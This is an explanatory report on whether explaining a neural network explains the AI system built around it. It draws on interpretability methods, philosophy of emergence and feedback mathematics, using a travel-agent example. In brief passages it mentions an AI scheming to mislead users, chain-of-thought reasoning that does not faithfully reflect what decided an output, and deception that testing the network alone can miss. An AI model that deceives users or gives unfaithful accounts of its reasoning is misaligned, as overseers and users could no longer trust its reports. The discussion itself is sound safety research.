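# Explaining a neural network versus explaining the AI system it runs in

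## Models, systems and what counts as explaining each

Interpretability is the study of why trained neural networks produce the outputs they do. Most of this research examines one network in isolation. The AI system that answers a customer or edits a file is a larger program that feeds text to the network, picks words from its output, stores notes, runs searches and sometimes exchanges messages with other such programs. An explanation of the network covers part of this system, and how large a part is disputed.

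In this report, a *model* is the trained neural network alone, which maps input text to probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). An *AI system* is software that combines one or more models with the code, settings and stored data that turn those probabilities into finished outputs or actions.

Common usage of "model" and "system" is looser. After the language models of 2023, many people treated the model as the main ingredient of any AI product. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) argued that this focus was already changing because the best results increasingly came from systems with several components. The terms are still used inconsistently. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched academic papers, laws and technical standards and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related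 terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. A 2024 memorandum from the OECD, whose wording many laws follow, uses "AI model" for a component of a system, for a representation of something else and for any input-output function. Company documents also vary. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters outside the network.

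### From one network to two agents

Arditi (2024), in *AI as systems not just models*, asks why an AI travel agent booked a flight to Hawaii rather than Bermuda. The answer depends on how much software surrounds the network, so it helps to build such an agent piece by piece. The details and numbers below are invented.

Given the text "For a week in the sun, fly to", the network returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, for example 0.5 for Hawaii, 0.3 for Bermuda, 0.2 for Madeira and almost nothing for the rest (counting each name as one token). Nobody has received a recommendation yet. Arditi calls a model in this state "an inert file sitting on disk". Because the network is a mathematical function, explaining the distribution requires only the input text, the network's architecture and its weights, which are the numbers set by training.

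A sampler turns the distribution into text by picking one token, appending it to the input and running the network again. If it always picks the most likely token, the answer is Hawaii every time. If it draws at random from the distribution, the answer is Bermuda three times in ten. Most samplers also have a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At *T* = 0.5, Hawaii rises from 0.5 to about 0.66 and Bermuda falls from 0.3 to about 0.24. Explaining the output therefore also requires the sampling rule, its settings and, for a single answer, the random draw. If the program answered "Bermuda" on Tuesday and "Hawaii" on Wednesday, the reason may be that the draws differed, and studying the network can explain only the probabilities. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*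 (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) counts a network with a sampler as the simplest kind of system.

Next, the company that runs the service adds a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before whatever the user types. The instruction is to favour partner hotels, which are all in Bermuda. The company also adds a memory, which holds a note from January that this user gets sick on long flights. The weights and the function they compute are unchanged, but the input is different, and Bermuda may now be the most probable answer. Explaining that answer requires the complete text that reached the network and the origin of each part of it. Studying the network can show that the note about long flights raised the probability of Bermuda. Explaining why the note was in the text requires looking at the code that saved it in January and fetched it today. Engineers call that code, which builds the prompts,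 manages the memory and handles the tools, a *scaffold* or *harness*.

Tools let the program do more than talk. When the network's output contains a fare search in an agreed format, the scaffold runs the search, pastes the result into the next input and calls the network again. The cycle repeats until there is a booking. A model in a scaffold that acts over many steps toward a goal is an *agent*; Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, likewise describe an agent as a language model plus perception, memory, tools and a loop of action and feedback. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, express the change in notation. A single prediction has the form *y* = *f*(*x*). An agent's run is a trajectory

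τ = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *s*_T),

where *s* is the agent's internal state at each step, *a* the action it takes and *o* the observation that comes back. Success and failure belong to the whole sequence. Suppose the Bermuda fare search times out and the scaffold passes on an empty list. The agent then books Hawaii, and each of the network's outputs along the way may be quite sensible given its input. To explain the booking one has to know what the tools returned, in what order, and what the scaffold did with it.

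Finally, add an agent that guards the travel budget and must approve each purchase. The travel agent proposes Bermuda, the budget agent objects to the price, and the travel agent comes back with Hawaii. This is a *multi-agent system*: several agents whose outputs become one another's inputs. The objection explains the switch to Hawaii, but the objection was itself a response to the earlier proposal, so neither agent's behaviour has a full explanation that leaves out the other. It also matters how many rounds the code allows and which agent begins. (Terms differ here. Zhu and colleagues keep "agentic system" for groups of agents, whereas Chaduvula and colleagues, some of them at the same institute in Toronto, use it for single agents as well.)

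The *deployment context* is everything outside the weights that affects behaviour in use: the instructions, users, tools, software that serves the model, other agents and any accumulated state.

### Where the model stops

The example separates the weights from everything else, but some items are harder to place. Sun and colleagues propose that an element is part of the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. They also include the architecture, because parameters compute nothing without a specification of how to apply them. By this test, the system prompt, the temperature setting and any database that the system searches are outside the model. A small trained adapter attached to a finished network, which is a common way to customise the network with little compute, is part of the model. Input and output filters are also part of it if they are trained classifiers,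 but not if they are plain rules.

Activations, the numbers that a network computes inside itself as it processes an input, also fall outside. They depend on the input as much as on the weights, and they vanish when the computation ends. Interpretability works largely by reading activations, and any such reading already concerns the network as it processes a particular text. A researcher who feeds it the text from a real deployment, including the system prompt and tool results, can therefore take much of the context into account while studying only the network.

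Where we draw the line between model and system affects who is responsible for what. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat over its obscene output because it traced that output to components they had added, and it did not fault the underlying model. Sun and colleagues treat their boundary as a tool for assigning such responsibilities and would revise or drop it if it stopped matching real differences in control.

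Abilities are equally hard to pin on the model. Arditi imagines three systems that share one network. One has instructions to answer mathematics questions at once, another to reason step by step first, and the last to reason step by step with a calculator at hand. Their scores will differ, so "mathematical ability" is a property of each system. When a developer reports a benchmark score for a model *m*, he argues, the number is roughly the best that any permitted system built on it achieved:

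reported score(*m*) ≈ max φ(*s*), taken over all systems *s* in *S*(*m*),

where φ(*s*) is the score of system *s* and *S*(*m*) is the set of systems built on *m*. The rules of a test usually narrow that set, for instance by banning calculators. The formula is an idealisation, since nobody searches every possible system, but a score in a table does always come from some choice of prompt and sampler.

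### Explanation, prediction and description

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosophy of science the view that a scientific explanation answers a "why" question, and they apply it to neural networks. These questions often contain a contrast, as Arditi's does. "Why Hawaii rather than Bermuda?" and "Why a booking, when the user only asked for prices?" are about the same event but need different answers.

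A prediction can be good without explaining anything. In one of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's examples, a report of a shark attack lets a forecaster say with 85 percent confidence that ice cream sales will be above average that day. The attack does not cause the sales, but hot weather may contribute to both. In another example, an AI recommends a stock. Its past successes give the user some reason to believe the tip, but they don't explain what about the business would make the stock rise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the difference between predicting and explaining matters most when the AI might be scheming to mislead the user, because its track record is then suspect.

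A complete description of a network may not explain it. For any network and input, one can write out every arithmetic operation, which formally proves that the network gives that output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and think it is rarely a good one, because it is neither short nor illuminating. An agent's log has a similar defect. It may record that a fare search returned nothing and that the agent then booked a trip to Hawaii, but not whether a successful search would have changed the booking. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a good explanation uses regularities to compress many observations into something brief, from which one can recover them or predict new ones. Compression alone is not enough, though, since zipping a file doesn't make it easier to understand.

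Explanations that look sound can conflict. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recall that two research teams studied how a network solves the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that cannot both be right. Matching the network's outputs is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this match *behavioural faithfulness* and also ask for *explanatory faithfulness*, the extent to which the intermediate values an explanation implies match the network's activations at each layer.

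People usually explain one another's actions by goals and reasons. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defends explaining AI systems' actions the same way. It argues that a correct low-level account of the algorithm does not make a high-level account in terms of agency incorrect, just as facts about neurons do not refute a person's reasons. It also argues that "why" questions about a system's actions often get their best answers at the high level. One such answer would be "It booked Hawaii because it was looking for the cheapest warm place." This is a philosophical argument about which descriptions are legitimate. Establishing that a particular agent has a particular goal requires evidence about that agent.

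### Tools for looking inside a network

Researchers have several ways to study what happens between a network's input and its output. The four below recur throughout the field.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. To find out whether the travel network represents a user's dislike of long flights, a researcher collects activations from many texts, labels each text by whether it expresses that dislike, and trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Chaduvula and colleagues therefore describe such methods as typically correlational.

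A probe finds only properties that someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train to discover properties without specifying them in advance. It rewrites each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and the use of few items. Researchers hope that each item, called a *feature*, stands for one recognisable concept, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that this method, despite its reputation for being data-driven, starts from the theoretical assumption that a network's features are sparsely active and combine by addition.

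A *circuit* is a set of connected components in a network that together carry out a computation. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues examined InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found that it had learned to detect cars by first detecting windows, wheels and car bodies. An explanation of a circuit describes what each component passes to which others. This is closer to a mechanism than a list of features is, but Chaduvula and colleagues point out that it still concerns a single inference step.

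An *intervention on activations* tests whether something inside the network affects its output. The researcher runs the network, changes some of its activations partway through, and lets the computation finish. The change can delete information or transplant it from another run. For example, given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a language model puts most of its probability on "Paris". A researcher might copy in activations from a run on "The Colosseum is in" and see whether "Rome" becomes more likely. If it does, the copied activations carried information about the landmark that the network uses.

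The methods work best in combination. Following Jacqueline Harding (2023), Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a pattern of activations *represents* a property only if it meets three conditions. First, a probe must be able to recover the property from the pattern, which is the only one of the three conditions a probe can establish. Second, removing the information about the property must make the network worse at its task. Third, adding that information when the input lacks the property must make the network predictably treat the input as if it had the property.

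### Mechanistic interpretability and its restriction to models

Research that uses circuits, sparse autoencoders and interventions is usually called *mechanistic interpretability*. Its practitioners have long argued over what "mechanistic" means. Under the definition Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose, an explanation of a neural network belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

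A *model-level* explanation accounts for why the network, considered in isolation, produces the output distribution it does. It does not cover the sampler, the prompting strategy or the tools.

*Ontic* means that the explanation refers to real entities. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation epistemic if it relies on a convenient fiction but still helps people to predict. It is harder to check whether an explanation of a network refers to real entities, because features, unlike bottles and desks, are not visible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend belief in features much as philosophers have defended belief in electrons, arguing that the success of the networks, and of explanations that predict their activations, would otherwise be a miracle. This argument supports belief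 in features in general, but does not establish that any particular feature found by a sparse autoencoder is real.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation traces a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. For example, heating a metal rod makes its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases their average spacing and makes the rod longer. Saying that the rod expanded because metals expand when heated only cites a law. Correlations don't meet the condition either, nor do explanations by purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood. Saying that the travel agent was looking for the cheapest warm place also falls short, unless someone shows which events inside the system this summarises.

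In the companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *falsifiable* if it yields testable predictions. For example, if a circuit supplies the answer "Paris", disabling it should lower the probability of "Paris". If the probability doesn't change, that is evidence against the claim.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that research outside their definition may be just as useful. They consider two of its four conditions, that explanations be ontic and causal-mechanistic, necessary to the field as its members practise it. They call the restriction to models "historically contingent" because one can imagine a causal-mechanistic approach to whole systems, but the field happened to form around methods for networks. In a footnote, they see an opening for a new field of system-level explanation, which might build on the existing one.

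A *system-level explanation* is an account of why the whole system behaved as it did, including how its parts and surroundings interacted. The other three conditions also apply to systems. Prompts, stored notes and search results are real things, code connects them in a definite order, and a claim that the empty fare list led to the Hawaii booking predicts what the system would have done with a full list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that explanations of the network alone are not enough for some systems, including groups of agents, and Zhu and colleagues want tools that trace causes across a whole run.

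Some existing work is already at this level, although the people who do it seldom call it interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi name capability evaluations, which measure a network together with its prompts and tools, and the reading of *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many systems write out before they answer. Researchers disagree about how much this reasoning explains. Arditi argues that systems must be using it because it improves their performance, and that users may be able to debug an agent from its reasoning and tool calls without examining the network's internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several studies in which models did not reliably describe the process behind their outputs, and conclude that such self-reports are not faithful explanations. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because better average scores show that the written steps affect the answers, but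 not that the steps in any one run include everything that decided it. For example, the travel agent could reason at length about fares while the instruction to favour partner hotels decided its choice. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend checking each stated intention against the log of what the agent then did and the results it got.

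## Philosophical arguments about explaining parts and wholes

A complete account of the travel agent's network might still not explain why the agent booked Hawaii. Philosophers of science have long asked how far knowledge of the parts explains the whole, and some of their distinctions apply directly to AI systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the problem in a short passage on the limits of mechanistic interpretability, where they rely on reasoning and comparison rather than experiment.

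### The argument that the network is not enough

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write, "Though models may think, only systems behave". Explaining an action therefore requires knowing how the system uses the model, in addition to having an explanation of the model. For a chatbot that always prints the most likely token, one sentence is enough to describe that use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim only that model-level explanations have limited power when the relation between model and system is complex or poorly understood.

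They expect this in systems that do extra computation at run time, for instance by calling the network many times and combining the answers. Suppose the network gives Hawaii a probability of 0.6 and Bermuda 0.4, and the scaffold draws eleven recommendations independently. If the scaffold follows the majority, it books Hawaii about 75 percent of the time. With 101 draws, it does so about 98 percent of the time. If it books Hawaii only when all eleven recommendations are for Hawaii, and otherwise asks the user, it books Hawaii in fewer than one run in 250. The network and its input are the same in all three cases, so even a perfect explanation of the 0.6 would not explain why the results differ.

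They also expect trouble where part of the work happens outside the network. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) defends "active externalism", the view that the environment plays an active role in driving thought. Its best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, since we would call the same process memory if it took place in his head. An AI agent may keep a similar notebook. A feature that researchers find in its network could then do no more than trigger a process elsewhere. For example, a feature that becomes active when the agent needs the traveller's preferences might only start a search of stored notes, so someone could describe the feature correctly without learning what the preferences are.

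Philosophers still dispute the conclusion about Otto. Some say that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas brain states have meaning without anyone assigning it. Others say that Clark and Chalmers assume from the start that a mind can extend beyond the head. Explaining an AI system doesn't require settling this dispute, because if changing a note changes the booking, the note belongs in the explanation whether or not it is part of a mind.

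Lastly, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a multi-agent system may have emergent properties that analyzing each agent separately explains poorly. They compare such systems to a flock of birds and a well-functioning marketplace.

### Three claims that the argument combines

Saying that the network is "not enough" can mean at least three things. The *input claim* is that the system determines what text the network receives, so explaining an action includes explaining where that text came from. The *arrangement claim* is that the behaviour of the whole depends on how its parts connect, so knowing each part by itself is not enough. The *underivability claim* is that nobody could derive the behaviour of the whole even from complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement.

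Philosophers discuss the underivability claim as strong emergence. *Varieties of Emergence* calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if truths about it are merely unexpected. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, describes emergence more broadly as dependence combined with partial autonomy, where the higher-level thing depends on its material parts at every moment but seems to have some causal role of its own.

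The examples support different claims. System prompts and stored notes that reach the network as text support the input claim. The eleven draws support the arrangement claim, because the input stays the same and only the rule for combining answers changes. They are also evidence against underivability, since a short calculation gave the result. The pointer supports one claim or the other, depending on what it points to. If the scaffold pastes the note into the next input, a researcher can find its effect in the network's activations at that step. If a separate program compares 400 fares and returns one, the comparison happens outside the network, and explaining the choice means studying that program and its place in the loop.

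Flocks are easier to explain than they look. In 1987 the programmer Craig Reynolds simulated lifelike flocks by having each bird avoid its neighbours, match their velocity and stay near them. No bird was programmed to produce the flock's shape, but the shape follows from these rules and the birds' starting positions.

In a small market, three buyers value a plane ticket at $300, $200 and $100, and three sellers will accept no less than $50, $150 and $250. If they all trade in one place at one price, any price between $150 and $200 balances supply and demand, and two tickets sell. If they are instead paired off in private, the $300 buyer with the $250 seller, the $200 buyer with the $150 seller and the $100 buyer with the $50 seller, all three tickets can sell, each at a different price. The traders and their valuations are the same in both cases, so the market price is not a fact about any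 one trader. It can still be derived from the valuations and the trading rule. Real traders also revise their valuations when they see prices, which makes the derivation harder but not impossible.

So these examples support the input claim and the arrangement claim, but none supports the underivability claim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't assert it for systems. Their closest remark is that low-level explanations may be difficult or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones. They compare this to the doubt over whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics, and they say this limit can be overcome.

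### When a whole is only the sum of its parts

The philosopher William Wimsatt devised a way to tell which properties of a system depend on how its parts are arranged. He asks what conditions would make a property of the whole a mere aggregate of its parts' properties, and he counts a property as emergent if it does not meet them. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, says that most scientists use "emergent" in roughly this way, for properties that depend on how the parts are organised, and that emergence in this sense is compatible with reduction.

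Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions for an aggregate:

- *Intersubstitution*: the property stays the same when parts trade places or when equivalent parts replace them.
- *Size scaling*: adding or removing parts may change the amount of the property but not its kind.
- *Decomposition and reaggregation*: the property stays the same when one divides the system into subgroups and puts it back together.
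- *Linearity*: the parts do not help or hinder one another in producing the property.

His example is a chain of ideal amplifiers whose total amplification is *A*₁ × *A*₂ × *A*₃ × *A*₄. Their order and grouping make no difference, and an extra amplifier adds another factor. (He accepts multiplication here because perceived loudness grows with the exponent.) But this assumes that the amplifiers are connected in series. If the same four are connected in a network with parallel branches, the total depends on which amplifier goes where. Total amplification looked like an aggregate property because people took the series arrangement for granted.

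Suppose nine AI travel agents work separately for one company. Their total computing bill meets all four conditions. One can swap two agents, introduce a tenth or add up the bill team by team, and no agent's costs affect another's. If the agents start messaging each other, linearity fails, because an agent that sends more messages gives the others more to read. The bill is still the sum of the agents' costs, but measuring each agent alone no longer predicts it.

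Suppose the nine agents now have to choose one destination for a group trip. If they speak in turn and the early proposals sway later speakers, changing the order may change the choice, so intersubstitution fails. Size scaling also fails, because a tenth agent could turn a five-to-four decision into a tie, which is a different kind of outcome. Experiments with groups of different sizes, discussed later, show larger effects. If the budget agent's objection makes the travel agent withdraw its proposal, linearity fails too.

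Decomposition and reaggregation can change the result even of a secret ballot. Suppose five agents prefer Bermuda and four prefer Hawaii. Bermuda wins a direct vote. Now suppose the agents form three teams, each of which casts one vote for its majority's choice. Two teams each have two Hawaii supporters and one Bermuda supporter, and the third has three Bermuda supporters. Hawaii wins by two teams to one, although no agent has influenced another or changed its preference. By Wimsatt's standard the decision is emergent, even though counting the votes explains it completely.

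This standard is easy to meet. Among the examples Wimsatt tabulates, only mass is a true aggregate without qualification. Calling a group's behaviour emergent therefore conveys little. He finds it more useful to ask which condition fails, for which division into parts, and by how much. He admits that the four conditions may not be fully independent.

Wimsatt started from the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between aggregates, composed systems and evolved systems. In a *composed* system, such as an engineer's circuit, the wiring determines what the whole does, but one can still learn everything about each part by studying it alone. In an *evolved* system, the parts have developed together, and the boundaries between them may be unclear. Networks with fixed weights make good parts for a composed system, because other agents change the text a network receives but not the function it computes.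 In principle, an experimenter can therefore measure that function in isolation and work out the group's behaviour from it. An agent with a memory fits less well, since a message it stores can alter how it responds later. Several agents trained together are closer to an evolved system.

Studying parts in isolation can also hide group effects. Wimsatt describes models that biologists built to test whether natural selection acts on groups of organisms. The models started from genes and individuals and included a simplifying assumption that amounted to assuming groups do not exist. In these models, group selection had no significant effect. An evaluation that gives each AI agent fixed prompts and averages the scores makes a similar assumption, so it could not detect any group effect.

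### Strong links within parts and weak links between them

Even when arrangement matters, it may be possible to study the parts separately for a while. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon explains that this works in *nearly decomposable* systems, where the parts of each subsystem interact strongly and the subsystems interact weakly with one another. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends on them only through aggregates, such as an average.

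His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the cubicles start at different temperatures. If two equal spaces exchange heat at rate *r*, the difference between their temperatures shrinks in proportion to e^(−2*rt*). Take *r* = 1 per hour between neighbouring cubicles and 0.01 per hour between two rooms. After three hours, about 0.2 percent of the difference between the cubicles remains, but 94 percent of the difference between the rooms does. The difference between the rooms takes ten days to fall below 1 percent. Since temperatures within each room even out in the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building after that.

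A group of AI agents resembles this building in that a network combines billions of numbers internally to produce a single token, whereas only text passes between agents. The other agents cannot affect the network while it is computing that token, so the short-run independence is exact.

The long-run condition is more doubtful. Unlike a heat flow, a message carries detail, and one sentence can reverse a decision. Simon noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow very specific, strong interactions over great distances. He also thought that social systems stay nearly decomposable partly because a person can hold only one conversation at a time. Software has no such limit, as a scaffold can put messages from fifty agents into one prompt. In Simon's account of the economy, consumption is an exception to near decomposability because it has strong links to most other sectors. A message board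 that every agent reads would be a similar exception in a group of agents. Agents that respond only to a summary, such as the share of the group in favour of Hawaii, do satisfy the condition. One can then replace the rest of the group with an average, which makes the mathematics far easier.

Simon's picture also assumes that subsystems nest inside larger systems. *Complex systems* (2011) objects that labour unions and business lobbies influence the state without being contained in it, and that they act in other systems as well. AI systems can overlap in similar ways. For example, rival companies' agents may query the same fare database or run on the same network, so a fault in the database or network could affect all of them even if they exchange no messages. Simon anticipated part of this difficulty. He granted that we might be largely unable to understand complex systems that have no hierarchy,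 and he left open how much of the hierarchy we see in the world is due to our overlooking whatever isn't hierarchical.

### Behaviour that only a simulation can derive

Simon thought that one could be a reductionist in principle and a holist in practice, since inferring the properties of the whole from the parts and the laws of their interaction may be far from trivial. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gives this middle position a definition. Take a system whose parts change according to some rule. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rule step after step. (This differs from the usage in *Varieties of Emergence*, where "weak" means unexpected.)

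Bedau illustrates the definition with the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives if two or three were. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has only five living cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau insists that even a being with unlimited computing speed would have to simulate the pattern to find this out. One can also build a general-purpose computer out of Life patterns, so no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever stabilise.

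The definition also covers systems with chance in them, because Bedau treats each random event as an external condition, so it is easy to apply to AI. A programmer who has the weights, the scaffold code, the first prompts, the sampler's random draws and everything that users and websites sent in can, in principle, run the group again and get the same behaviour. The underivability claim is therefore very hard to defend for software. Bedau also objects to strong emergence more generally, because it requires wholes to have causal powers that do not come from the parts, which he finds "uncomfortably like magic", and because its defenders kept citing the same scientific papers from some twenty-five years earlier.

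But a simulation is a poor explanation. Bedau concedes that such derivations are full of accidental detail, can be too long for anyone to survey, and can obscure a simpler account at the level of the whole. Rerunning the agents would reproduce the trip to Hawaii without making the reason for it any clearer.

Bedau's other example shows how one might find the simpler account. In a model by Norman Packard, simulated creatures search a grid for food, and their genes determine how they react to what is nearby. In a later version, each creature also carries a gene for its own mutation rate. Over many runs, selection drove the rates down until they clustered around 0.001 to 0.01, though no rule in the program specifies this range. Bedau and his colleagues proposed that these rates balance preserving strategies that work with trying new ones. If so, destroying the useful strategies should temporarily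 favour more mutation. At step 333,333 of one run, they scrambled the behavioural genes of every creature. The average mutation rate rose sharply and, as the population recovered, fell back to its old level. Their explanation describes the population as a whole and omits most individual events, yet it yielded a prediction that an intervention could have refuted.

According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, critics object that defining weak emergence by what one can derive makes it a feature of our knowledge and not of the world. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau defends the view that weakly emergent patterns have a kind of explanatory autonomy. For someone choosing how to study a group of agents, this dispute matters less than whether there is a shortcut for deriving the group's behaviour. Bedau's definition requires that there be none, which is difficult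 to prove because the behaviour may look weakly emergent until someone finds the right formula.

### Choosing the level and the grain

In the philosopher Carl Craver's account of *levels of mechanism*, one thing is at a lower level than another if it is a component of the mechanism that produces the other's behaviour. Levels don't depend on size, and no single scale ranks everything, so not everything has to belong to either a "model level" or a "system level". The network, the sampler and the fare search are all one level below the booking, as components of the mechanism that produces it. Circuits are components of the mechanism that produces the network's output. It makes no sense to ask whether a circuit is above or below a line of code in the fare search, because neither is part of the other.

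Craver also offers a test for what counts as a component. Changing the part should change the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole should change what the part does. If disabling a weather tool never alters a booking, and making a booking never activates the tool, then the tool is not part of the explanation of bookings, even though it is in the same system. Without a limit like this, a system-level explanation would have to include everything in the system.

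Even the right components can be described in too much detail. Hilary Putnam's example is a rigid board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide passes through the square hole but not the round one. One could in principle calculate this from the positions and forces of all the atoms. Putnam considers it a better explanation that the peg and board are rigid and the peg's cross-section fits only the square hole. This explanation is shorter, and it holds for both wooden and steel pegs, even though their atoms are quite different.

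Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. The right choice depends on the purpose. A rough account may be enough to monitor or steer a model, whereas a guarantee about a safety-critical system may need much more detail. The same holds outside the network. Preferences and teams alone can explain the ballot in three teams well, but that explanation is too coarse to show why an agent preferred Bermuda in the first place. A study of the network may supply the missing detail.

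### Replies in defence of explaining the network

Mechanistic interpretability, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, does not aim to explain systems, so it should not be faulted for failing to do so. The field also has experience with how parts relate to wholes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call networks an exemplar of the pitfalls of reductionism because a complete record of a network's arithmetic does not explain how it works. A circuit already explains how parts of a network are arranged, and a similar approach could work on a scaffold.

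This answers the charge that the field has failed at its task, but it doesn't justify every use of the results. Many researchers hope to contribute to AI safety and governance, which are concerned with what systems do. Someone who finds no sign of deception in a network under test needs further assumptions about prompts, memory and other agents to conclude that the deployed agent is honest.

Another reply is that "emergent" may be a name for whatever nobody has analysed yet. An electronic oscillator consists of a coil, a capacitor and a resistor connected to a voltage source. None of them oscillates alone, so oscillation might seem to be a new power of the whole, but as Wimsatt points out, circuit theory derives the frequency from the properties of the parts. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* quotes the modeller Joshua Epstein, who sees the belief in stronger emergence as an attempt to preserve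 a "mystery gap" between large and small scales. Likewise, a report that a group of agents developed an "emergent preference" may mean only that no member had the preference beforehand. The reply is convincing against the underivability claim, but it leaves the arrangement claim intact, because circuit theory explains the oscillator by describing how its parts connect.

The most important reply is that the decisions in all these systems pass through a network. Write *x*_t for the text that a network receives at step *t*, *a*_t for the action that follows from its output, and *o*_t for whatever comes back from tools or other agents. Then

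*a*_t ~ *f*(*x*_t) and *x*_(t+1) = *g*(*x*_t, *a*_t, *o*_t),

where *f* stands for the network with its sampler and *g* for the scaffold. Once *x*_t is fixed, nothing else in the system can affect the probabilities of the next action. Any influence from memory, instructions or other agents must already be in the text. Moreover, people wrote *g* and can usually read it, whereas *f* contains billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. If the other agents run on the same network, much of *o*_t comes from *f* as well. On this view, system-level explanation is mostly model-level explanation with the right inputs, plus some bookkeeping.

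There are exceptions, such as a scaffold that automatically cancels a booking when a payment times out. A larger problem is that the details of a network do not necessarily explain everything that passes through it. Every purchase in the ticket market passes through a human brain, yet neuroscience would not help explain why the price was between 150 and 200 dollars. It might help a great deal in explaining why one buyer would pay 300. Researchers can test which case applies to a group of AI agents by replacing its network with a different one. If the group behaves much as before, the explanation probably lies in the arrangement. If the behaviour changes while the scaffold, the prompts and the rules of exchange stay the same, the network is part of the explanation.

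## Formal theory of feedback and group behaviour

An AI system's output often changes what its network reads next. For example, an AI travel agent books a hotel, the hotel enrols the traveller in a loyalty scheme, and the next prompt mentions the membership. The mathematics of such feedback shows what we need to know about the network's surroundings, as well as the network itself, to predict the system's long-run behaviour. Its results are proofs and calculations, so they hold wherever their assumptions do. The main difficulty in applying them to AI systems is whether those assumptions hold.

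### One network, several outcomes

The loop between an agent's network and its scaffold can be extended to everything around them. Let *x*_t be the state of this larger loop at step *t*, including the text that the network receives, and *y*_t the output. Then

*y*_t ~ *p*(*y* | *x*_t) and *x*_(t+1) = *h*(*x*_t, *y*_t, *e*_t).

Here *p* is the network with its sampler, *h* covers the scaffold, tools, users and other agents, and *e*_t stands for outside events such as an airport strike. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, splits a single agent's loop into finer steps, each with its own function. Its equations specify how the memory changes but not how the next observation arises, which depends on the world outside the agent.

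The same *p* can produce opposite behaviour. Suppose the travel network always books either Hawaii or Bermuda. It books Hawaii with probability 0.5 when the prompt includes no loyalty membership, 0.9 when it includes a Hawaii membership, and 0.1 when it includes a Bermuda membership. A traveller starts without a membership and takes many trips.

| Surroundings | Long-run share of trips to Hawaii |
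|---|---|
| Neither island has a loyalty scheme | 50 percent |
| Only Hawaii's hotels enrol their guests | 90 percent |
| Only Bermuda's hotels enrol their guests | 10 percent |
| Both do, but a traveller may join only one scheme, for life | 90 percent for half of all travellers, 10 percent for the other half |

For this example, the three probabilities describe the network completely and are correct in every row, but they do not show which row applies. The surroundings alone do not determine how often the network books Hawaii either, since a network that ignored memberships would book it half the time in all four rows.

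To get a definite answer, one has to add the rule *h*, the probabilities of the outside events and the starting state. Together with *p*, they give the probability of moving from any state *x* to any state *x*′:

*P*(*x*′ | *x*) = Σ_y *p*(*y* | *x*) · Pr[*h*(*x*, *y*, *e*) = *x*′].

The long-run share of time π(*x*) that the loop spends in each state then satisfies π(*x*′) = Σ_x π(*x*) *P*(*x*′ | *x*). If there are finitely many states and each can eventually lead to every other, this equation has only one solution, and the long-run shares don't depend on the starting state. That condition fails in the last row of the table, because a member of one scheme can never join the other. To explain why one traveller keeps going to Hawaii, we therefore have to go back to the first booking, which was a coin toss.

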